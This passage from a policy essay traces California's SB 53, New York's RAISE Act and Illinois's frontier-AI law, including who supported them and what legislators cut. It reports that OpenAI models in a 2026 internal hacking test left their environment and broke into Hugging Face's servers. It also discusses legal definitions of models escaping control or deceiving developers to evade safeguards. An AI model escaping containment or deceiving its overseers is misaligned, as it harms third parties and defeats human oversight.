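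A better objection to the tobacco comparison is that smoking was already killing people, and outside researchers could count the deaths. Deaths from a pathogen made with AI's help are still hypothetical, and the developer may not know the risk either. The comparison therefore fits bias and privacy violations better than catastrophes. The group had a closer parallel for future harms in the oil industry. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming quite accurately decades ahead, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

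### What companies would disclose

The working group named five subjects on which developers tell the public too little. It took its figures from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers.

| Subject | What disclosure could reveal | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether owners consented, and whether the data includes child sexual abuse material | 32% |
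| Safety practices | Which risks the developer found, and what it did about them | 47% for risks, 31% for measures against them |
| Security | How well the developer protects an unreleased model from theft | Not given |
| Tests before release | How much access outside testers had, and who paid them | Not given |
| Use after release | Where people use the model, and where it does harm | 15% |

Ethics groups had asked for the first and last of these for years, and security and testing before release had been central to SB 1047. A company can publish information on all five, so neither camp had to give up its priorities for the other's. Satisfying both was harder in the EU's code of practice because each risk that companies were required to assess meant more testing.

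Bommasani and colleagues also argued that disclosure would place little burden on companies. Developers already produce much of this information for their own use, and their competitors know some of it. A company could give sensitive details to the government instead of the public, or warn affected firms about a security flaw before publishing it.

The group wanted outsiders to check what companies disclosed. Thousands of independent researchers are willing to test models, and they have more varied backgrounds than a company's own staff. But many developers' terms of service prohibit such research, so someone who finds a flaw could lose access or face a lawsuit. The group favoured a *safe harbor*, a legal protection for good-faith testing like the one security researchers have.

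Whistleblowers could reveal what companies don't disclose. Most existing protections cover reports of illegal acts, but an AI company may break its own safety policy without breaking any law. An engineer might learn, for example, that her employer skipped a promised test before releasing a model. The working group suggested that legislators consider protecting such reports and discussed covering contractors too.

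### Learning from accidents

*Adverse-event reporting* is a system for collecting reports of harm after a product is in use. Airlines and vaccine makers have long had such systems. The working group proposed requiring AI developers to report certain incidents and allowing users to do so. Regulators would pass the reports to whichever agency had the relevant expertise.

This system spares regulators from having to predict every harm. They could define an incident by its result, such as an injury or a financial loss, and find out the causes later. The group wanted to start with a short list of reportable harms, since too many trivial reports would hide the serious ones. It admitted that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, and that an agency needs staff to read the reports.

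The Greenlining Institute (2025), a racial-equity group that had lobbied for AB 2930, argued that the state should keep all the reports in one database. If a mental-health chatbot gave a Black woman harmful advice, the developer could learn little from her report alone, but many similar reports could show that the training data had left out people like her. The same database could reveal that several models were giving people dangerous help with chemistry.

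### Why no single threshold will do

Bommasani and colleagues considered four ways to decide which developers a law should cover: the company's size, the cost of training, the model's performance in tests, and the model's effect on the public. They advised against relying on company size, because a small firm such as DeepSeek can build an influential model and a huge retailer may only be experimenting with AI.

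Training compute is the most common measure of cost. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and cloud companies may be able to check it. But it doesn't measure how many people will use the model or for what. A compute threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 operations takes 0.8 × 10^26 and drops below SB 1047's threshold without becoming any safer. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs, which a training threshold doesn't count.

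The working group concluded that compute should serve at most as a first filter, and that legislators should choose a measure that fits their purpose. To prevent cyberattacks, they could test how well models find software flaws, and to prevent large-scale discrimination, they could look at how many employers and landlords rely on a model. This approach would have answered AlgorithmWatch's objection to the EU's tiers.

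The alternatives also have problems. Nobody knows how many people use a model until after its release, when it is too late to change how the developer collected the data. Experts also disagree about which safety tests to trust. The group therefore wanted legislators to be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its level.

### What each side said about the draft

Safety groups were pleased with the draft. Encode (2025), a co-sponsor of SB 1047, said its recommendations on outside audits and whistleblowers included key provisions of that bill. Encode was already sponsoring a new whistleblower bill, so it had good reason to stress the resemblance. Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project told CalMatters (2025) that there was "something for people on both sides". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also supported SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted it to say what companies should do.

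The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group that studies advanced AI, made the most detailed case for compute thresholds. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), two of its staff agreed that compute makes a good first filter and proposed adding tests of what a model can do. They were most worried that legislators would forget to provide for updating the threshold. They said SB 1047 had allowed updates only for inflation, but the bill also let a state agency change the operations threshold. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), also by institute staff, warned against shielding AI companies from lawsuits. The final report specifies that its safe harbor is for researchers, not developers.

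Rights groups also liked the draft but suggested additions. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) praised its "evidence-seeking" approach and its focus on transparency, but warned that vague rules would lead to *transparency-washing*, in which companies publish token documents and change nothing. It wanted developers to publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat their tests, and it wanted incentives for companies to let independent testers examine models before release. It also asked the working group to address the First Amendment, since courts can strike down laws that compel speech. The working group did so in the final version, advising that required disclosures be factual and not too burdensome.

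The Greenlining Institute thought outside assessment was essential but "not enough". It also wanted developers to design models with the communities the models would affect, and consumers to have a private right of action. The final report recommends neither, but it supports voluntary reports from users, which the institute had also wanted.

Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy was the least satisfied. His group had co-sponsored three bills in 2024 to protect voters from AI. He told CalMatters that the draft mainly urged California to wait and see, and that this could slow bills on harms already documented.

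Companies and their trade associations liked the emphasis on transparency more than some of the details. Anthropic called transparency "low-cost, high-impact" and noted that no law even required developers to have a safety policy. It particularly liked the sections on theft and national-security tests, which described practices it said it already followed. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association praised the group's attention to existing laws. Her association was then opposing a bill that would have made developers disclose their use of copyrighted material, though training data was one of the five subjects on the group's list.

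The App Association (2025) said that the focus on training data "may be excessive" and asked for disclosure of how well a system performs instead. Its letter mentions "medical product sponsors", so part of it was probably written for another consultation. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* questions whether new rules are needed. The alliance, which promotes open-source AI, argued that the risk depends on the use, since summarising a restaurant menu is harmless but summarising a patient's symptoms may not be.

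These comments mostly support the idea that both camps could accept disclosure because it didn't require them to rank present and future harms. None of the rights groups objected to the attention to catastrophic risk, and none of the safety groups objected to disclosure about data or bias. But agreement was easier because the working group endorsed no bill and left out AI's effects on jobs and the environment. The final version also leaned further towards the safety camp's concerns, as the evidence of risk that the group added after March was mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

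### Disclosure now, prohibitions later

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The working group recommended no such ban. A developer could follow its advice, publish a report saying a model was dangerous, and release the model anyway. Critics could fairly say the two camps agreed on transparency by postponing the question of what to forbid, on which they might well have disagreed. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that transparency alone does not prevent or repair harm.

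Supporters reply that legislators need the disclosures to write good rules later. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, made this argument for SB 53, the disclosure law that grew out of the report. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, he said the bill would help provide "all the evidence we need" for well-informed AI policy. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, after legislators removed a requirement for independent audits.

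The reply is reasonable for catastrophic risks, since the companies hold much of the evidence. It is much weaker for scams, sexual deepfakes and bias, because the working group itself said the evidence of harm was already established. Stein was right that legislators did not need to wait for disclosures before acting on those problems.

Even for catastrophic risks, better evidence may not lead to better rules. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and two years later the government still required only a cautious one-line warning on cigarette packs. The working group called for a concrete plan to act on what companies disclose, but did not say which test results should stop a release.

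## California's SB 53

SB 53 began as a modest proposal on whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing service first planned in SB 1047. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the working group's final report, Wiener used the group's advice to expand the bill, requiring the largest AI companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Assembly passed it by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

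### What developers have to do

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are *large frontier developers* and have most of the duties. The San Francisco Public Press reported that there were five when the bill became law: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

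A September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) sets out what a large developer must do:

- publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year
- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part
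- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- send the same office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish those who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

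Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but their transparency reports need only basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. The internal-use summaries are due every three months, but a company may propose "another reasonable schedule", according to the statute as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

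SB 53 centres on the framework, which each developer writes for itself, so a developer that promises less in it has less to comply with. The law does not require a developer to promise, for example, that outside biologists will test every model before release. But if the framework includes that promise, skipping the tests is a violation, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

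Anthropic supported the bill, which it thought did enough to be useful. In its letter to the committee, it said that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and its main competitors already followed. It argued that without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. That is a reasonable case for a legal minimum, but SB 53 sets that minimum at whatever the companies themselves promise.

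The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
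- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes many harms. If criminals used a model for 30 separate cyberattacks costing $50 million each, the damage would total $1.5 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. If they supervised the model closely, the attacks might not count no matter how much damage they caused. Biased decisions about jobs or loans don't count however many people they affect, and CalMatters reported complaints that the definition also leaves out disinformation and environmental damage. AI Now's Sarah Myers West had made a similar objection to SB 1047.

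### What legislators cut

The bill was at its strongest in July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added independent audits. In their July analysis (2025), the committee's staff compared developers that assess themselves to students marking their own exams. The audits would have started in 2030, because there were not yet enough qualified auditors. By 5 September, the audits and much else had been removed from the bill.

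| | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | Contractors protected | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Theft of a model | Always reportable | Reportable if someone is killed or injured |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes injury or property loss | Reportable if someone is killed or injured |
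| Internal-use risk assessments | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislators, on advice from the Department of Technology |

Legislators also barred cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models. But another change broadened the bill. The number of casualties required for a catastrophe fell from 100 to 50 after Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, asked Wiener in a hearing why it was 100.

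It is unclear who asked for each cut. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had been involved. Wiener had held talks with the trade association TechNet, and Anthropic had given technical help. Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions" when asked who made the individual edits.

The most specific regret came from a supporter of the bill, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), who objected to the new rule on stolen *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model). She said a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it leaves the whole model insecure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, explained to the same newspaper that a thief can train the safeguards away. A report of the theft is of little use once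 somebody has been hurt.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late changes that narrowed the whistleblower rules. SB 53 doesn't protect outside specialists hired to look for dangerous abilities in a model, though they may be the first to find one.

Critics also attacked the lower penalty. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that $1 million for an event with 50 victims comes to $20,000 per life. This is a little unfair, because the penalty is for breaking the law's disclosure rules or the company's own framework, not for the deaths, and victims can still sue under other laws. But the penalty is small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum for a large developer. Tsalidis thought even a low penalty was worth having, since without one companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply".

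### The two registers compared

The committee's September register has 56 entries in support of SB 53, compared with 39 in its June 2024 register for SB 1047 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

The table counts each organisation once, so Encode's three entries in 2025 count as one. Each organisation goes in the row for its main work, whatever its reason for backing the bill. Businesses and investors count as companies even if they do safety research. The ethics row includes privacy groups and groups that campaign against the power of large technology companies. "Other" holds everyone else, including Encode, which has roots in both ethics and safety, and a few organisations too obscure to place. Some of the small firms on the 2024 list are hard to identify, so that year's company count could be off by two or three.

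| Supporters | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Ethics and privacy groups | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Labour | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Child-protection and youth groups | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Companies and investors | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Other | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 39 | 38 | 54 |

Ethics, labour and child-protection groups made up 1 of the 39 listed supporters of SB 1047 and 21 of the 54 for SB 53. The number of safety groups barely changed, but most of the groups were different. The CAIS Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, is not on the 2025 lists. The Secure AI Project replaced it as a sponsor, alongside Encode and Economic Security California Action.

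The seven ethics and privacy groups are Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action, Tech Oversight California, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Center for Digital Democracy, the Public Interest Privacy Center and the Transparency Coalition. Oakland Privacy had registered "support if amended" on SB 1047 and gave SB 53 full support. The list of supporters also includes Common Sense Media, one of the new child-protection groups, and a mothers' campaign against media addiction. The best-known ethics groups were still missing. EFF, which had also registered "support if amended" on SB 1047, doesn't appear in any column for SB 53, and neither do AI Now or DAIR.

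Comparing SB 1047's supporters in June 2024 with SB 53's in September 2025 exaggerates the change, because SB 1047's coalition also grew late in the session. ParentsTogether and the California Federation of Labor Unions, two of the apparent newcomers, were already backing SB 1047 by the time Newsom vetoed it. The July 2025 register is a fairer comparison because it comes from the same committee at a similar stage. It lists 38 supporters, of which 9 were ethics, labour and child-protection groups, still far more than a year earlier.

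### Why the list grew

One possible explanation is that more groups had come to agree with the safety camp. The best evidence is a letter of 7 August, published by Encode AI (2025), in which 34 organisations asked the Assembly Appropriations Committee to pass the bill. Common Sense Media, the Labor Federation, the Iron Workers and the Center for AI and Digital Policy signed it alongside FLI and Redwood Research.

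The argument in the letter is almost entirely about catastrophic risk. The signatories quoted the working group's finding that evidence was growing on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and called these the risks that SB 53 aimed to address. They left out the harms for which the group had found the evidence already strong, such as bias and sexual deepfakes. A union or a children's group that signed was endorsing the safety camp's reasons. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women had not quite done that in 2024, when they wrote their own letters about SB 1047.

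But the letter was also easy to sign. It stressed that the bill prescribed no technical standards, put no burden on small companies and required little that large ones weren't already doing. An organisation could accept all of that without considering bioweapons a greater concern than biased hiring. Oakland Privacy and TechEquity Action didn't sign it, so their support for the bill is weaker evidence of whether they shared the letter's reasoning.

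The cuts that weakened the bill in August and September can't be why these groups joined. Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action and Common Sense Media were on the July register, when the bill still protected contractors, and the August letter explicitly backed the version with audits. No group on the July register dropped off after the cuts, though the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

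Even in July, however, SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047. It never banned the release of dangerous models, and it lacked SB 1047's record-keeping rule for cloud companies. EFF had objected to that rule, and a privacy group would probably have disliked it too. Its absence may have helped win over Oakland Privacy, but it evidently wasn't enough to bring EFF back.

The milder text had a clearer effect on industry. The number of registered opponents, including those who wanted amendments, fell from 21 in June 2024 to 9. The California Chamber of Commerce softened its position to "oppose unless amended". It pointed out that the working group had advised against using company size to decide who is covered, as the $500 million threshold does. Meta called the signed law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, according to Tech Policy Press, although two trade associations whose members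 include some of the large companies had called for a veto.

Better organising probably explains most of the growth after July. Sixteen organisations joined the register between July and September, and eight of them were child-protection or youth groups. It is unlikely that so many similar groups found a bill on frontier models independently in the same eight weeks. The sponsors had also kept some of their allies from 2024. Economic Security California Action and SEIU California, which were active on bills about discrimination and work, could vouch for SB 53 to groups that had never dealt with a safety organisation.

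### OpenAI's subpoenas

While the bill was in the Assembly, OpenAI gave some of its critics a shared grievance. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from the company on Nathan Calvin at his home. Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had worked on SB 1047 for the CAIS Action Fund. He disclosed this in October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, and said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using its court fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

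NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas. They included FLI and the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. The San Francisco Foundation, a local charity, and Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses, also received them, though neither works mainly on catastrophic risk.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side in the case, which concerned OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional company. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that had sided with Musk, and that it had not opposed SB 53. His reply explains the questions about Musk's money, but it poorly explains why OpenAI wanted Calvin's messages with legislators. Most of the subpoena recipients had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, so they shared an opponent but not necessarily a view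 of what AI laws should contain.

### The first year of the law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level and OpenAI had released it without those safeguards.

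OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model. The weakness of a law that enforces a company's own promises is that the company writes them and, when accused of a breach, can say it meant something narrower. SB 53 also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Still, the Midas Project could now allege a violation of the law, whereas before 2026 a company that broke this kind of safety promise mostly risked embarrassment.

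A more serious test came in July 2026. OpenAI had told its models to hack during an internal test, but the models left the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, KQED reported.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody was killed or injured, so it was not a reportable loss of control or theft of a model, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. The other clause that might apply covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, and applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could use either condition to argue that the clause did not apply. Under the July 2025 text, a loss of control that caused property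 loss was reportable, so the break-in would probably have qualified if it cost Hugging Face any money.

Attorney General Rob Bonta acted anyway, opening a formal investigation in August and serving OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta blames the missing safeguards for the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but California also has older and broader laws against deceiving the public.

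Calvin saw the break-in as a reason to regret the 2024 veto. He told Mission Local that under SB 1047 California could have begun setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent "these sort of loss-of-control incidents". Because the audits would have been annual, they might have missed this one. But the bill also required developers to prevent unreasonable risks, and the state could have enforced that requirement as well as OpenAI's own framework.

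Ziosi and a dozen colleagues were more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. They called SB 53 "a critical first step" but urged California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to build up its capacity to test models. One of them, Cuéllar, had helped lead Newsom's working group and has since moved to Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

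The public has seen little of those reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

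## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois frontier AI law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored the New York bill. It was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 because it would have barred companies from releasing dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on a rewrite that removed the ban. In 2026 Illinois adopted a similar law that also requires an annual independent audit, a provision that legislators in California and New York had dropped.

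### The bill of June 2025

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. It defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, the same thresholds as in SB 1047. The bill also covered models made by *knowledge distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A large developer therefore couldn't avoid the rules by releasing a smaller copy of its best model.

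Before releasing a frontier model, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, add safeguards and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of *critical harm*, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The definition covered only harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human intervention.

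Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Incidents included the theft of a model, a critical failure of the controls on it, and a model acting without a user's request. The event had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

The sponsors had already made concessions. An earlier draft on the New York State Senate website required annual outside audits and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, but the version voted on in June dropped both provisions. The draft also held a developer responsible for a criminal's actions if its work had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June text set a stricter test, requiring that the developer's activities be a substantial factor and that the crime be foreseeable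 and preventable.

That change weakens one of the industry's main objections. The AI Alliance complained that the bill made developers liable for "downstream uses they cannot control", which describes the earlier draft better than the revised one. Its other complaint, that counting operations is an outdated way to choose which models to regulate, applied to both versions. The free-market R Street Institute published a joint letter from several organisations, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, which warned of "unworkable burdens" on developers.

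### What the governor removed

Hochul responded by proposing a near-copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). After negotiations, she signed the original bill on 19 December, on the understanding that legislators would replace its text the following year. They did so with S 8828, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

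The table compares the two New York texts with the Illinois law.

| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as amended RAISE Act |
| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | Same as amended RAISE Act |
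| Release of dangerous models | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Theft of a model | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Reportable if someone is killed or injured | Same as amended RAISE Act |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | For staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
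| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as amended RAISE Act |

Hochul wrote in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of the release ban, which depended on what a court would consider an "unreasonable" risk, but it doesn't explain the 90% cut in maximum penalties.

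The new revenue test exempts some developers that the sponsors had wanted to cover. A start-up that had raised $2 billion and spent $150 million training a frontier model, but earned only $40 million in revenue, would have had all the duties under the June text. Under the amended law, it would have to publish basic facts about its models and report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. City & State pointed out that the original test would also have covered more foreign companies, such as Chinese developers with low revenues.

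Legislators won back a few provisions that SB 53 lacks. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The Attorney General can sue developers that fail to report. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive and review the reports and can write regulations. Large developers must register with the office, name their main owners and pay its costs, according to the New York State Senate's text of S 8828.

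The shorter deadline matters less than it seems, because the amended law copies California's narrow list of incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. Under the June 2025 text, OpenAI would probably have had to report this to New York as a critical failure of its controls within 72 hours of learning about it. That text would have been in force by then, since it was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law. Under the amended law, as under SB 53, the company probably wouldn't have to report such a break-in, because nobody was hurt and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

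### Parents, unions and dancers

Some of the most visible campaigners for the RAISE Act had little connection to the safety camp. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and the family advocacy group ParentsTogether organised a letter to Hochul, dated 12 December, in which more than 150 parents asked her to sign the bill as legislators had passed it (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Some of the parents had lost children to what they described as the harms of AI chatbots and social media.

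The parents wrote that companies would have to hold back a model that "encourages self-harm in minors" until they fixed it, which was a generous reading of the bill. A chatbot that drove one teenager to suicide would have fallen far short of the threshold of 100 victims. But the June text did not require all the victims to be harmed in one incident, so a lawyer could have argued that it covered a model likely to push 100 teenagers into serious self-harm, if the model's conduct amounted to a crime. Hochul's rewrite ruled out that argument by limiting the law to single incidents.

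When the bill passed the Senate, Gounardes presented it to parents as protection for their children, asking whether they would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). The Tech Oversight Project also co-signed a coalition letter in November that compared AI to social media, which legislators had left unregulated for more than a decade while it harmed young people.

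Other supporters fitted the bill to their own concerns:

- Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, a union of state workers, wrote an article with Bores. Bores and Spence (2025), in *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, argued that keeping the public safe is the basic job of any public employee.
- Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) described the bill as groundwork for "stronger future protections for cultural workers".
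- Two students, Matthew Steves and Kate Francke, complained in the Buffalo News that they had to follow rules and AI companies did not, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025).
- Accountable Tech (2025), which had also campaigned for SB 1047, backed the bill alongside youth activists.

The dancers, like the actors' union in California, treated a law on catastrophic risk as a first step towards laws that would help them more directly. AI Now, DAIR and EFF are not among the supporters named in these statements. New York's committees don't print lists of positions as California's do, so the absence of these groups is weaker evidence than it was in California.

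The campaigners had asked Hochul not to water the bill down, but they celebrated when she signed the weakened version. In a statement on 20 December, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) called the signing "a key victory" over Big Tech and did not mention the lost release ban or the lower penalties. Bores said the sponsors had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, also welcomed the law's alignment with California's because it reduced the number of different rules its members had to follow.

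### The Illinois law and its audits

Two Democrats, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, sponsored Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a law on frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

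Most of the Illinois law repeats the text of California's and New York's laws. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start registering with the state. The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

The audit clause in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats much of the wording of the one New York's legislators dropped. Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor with experience of frontier safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site and take no notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important failures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The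 developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

If a developer has promised tests by outside biologists, the auditor can ask for the contracts, dates and results, and will find out if the company did not test one of its models. In California, the Attorney General would probably have to learn about the missed tests from a whistleblower or a journalist.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53 and helped shape the Illinois bill, acknowledged a limit of these audits. He told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. As a next step, he wanted outsiders to judge whether models are ready for release. The trade association TechNet complained instead that auditors would have to make "highly subjective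 determinations" about safety without national standards. The law's text mostly supports Wisor, since the audit checks whether a company complies with its framework. TechNet still has a point where a framework is vague, because an auditor checking a promise of "appropriate" security has to decide what is appropriate.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told senators in April that although the company preferred federal rules, matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer that must produce an audit for Illinois will have it for customers everywhere, so other states get some of the benefit without passing the requirement themselves. If Congress passes its own law, companies can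 follow that instead, but only if its audit requirements are at least as strict.

Didech argued that the dangers were not theoretical, citing an attack on a town's water utility in which the attackers had used AI and what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting. The bill is narrower than these examples suggest. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert help with weapons of mass destruction but not with guns, and it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Like the parents in New York, he used harms people had already seen to win support for a law about much larger ones.

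Dougherty's report names no ethics group, union or parents' group among the bill's supporters, so it is poor evidence of whether the camps were working together in Illinois. Didech had introduced another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, that might have given them more reason to work together. It would have required both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and it included audits and whistleblower protections. A third bill, *SB3312*, would have set up a public computing service called ILCompute, an idea that EFF had liked in SB 1047. The bill that became law has neither the chatbot rules nor the computing service.

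CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. The Michigan bill's sponsor, Sarah Lightner, is a Republican, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Neither state had enacted its bill when Pritzker signed the Illinois law.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

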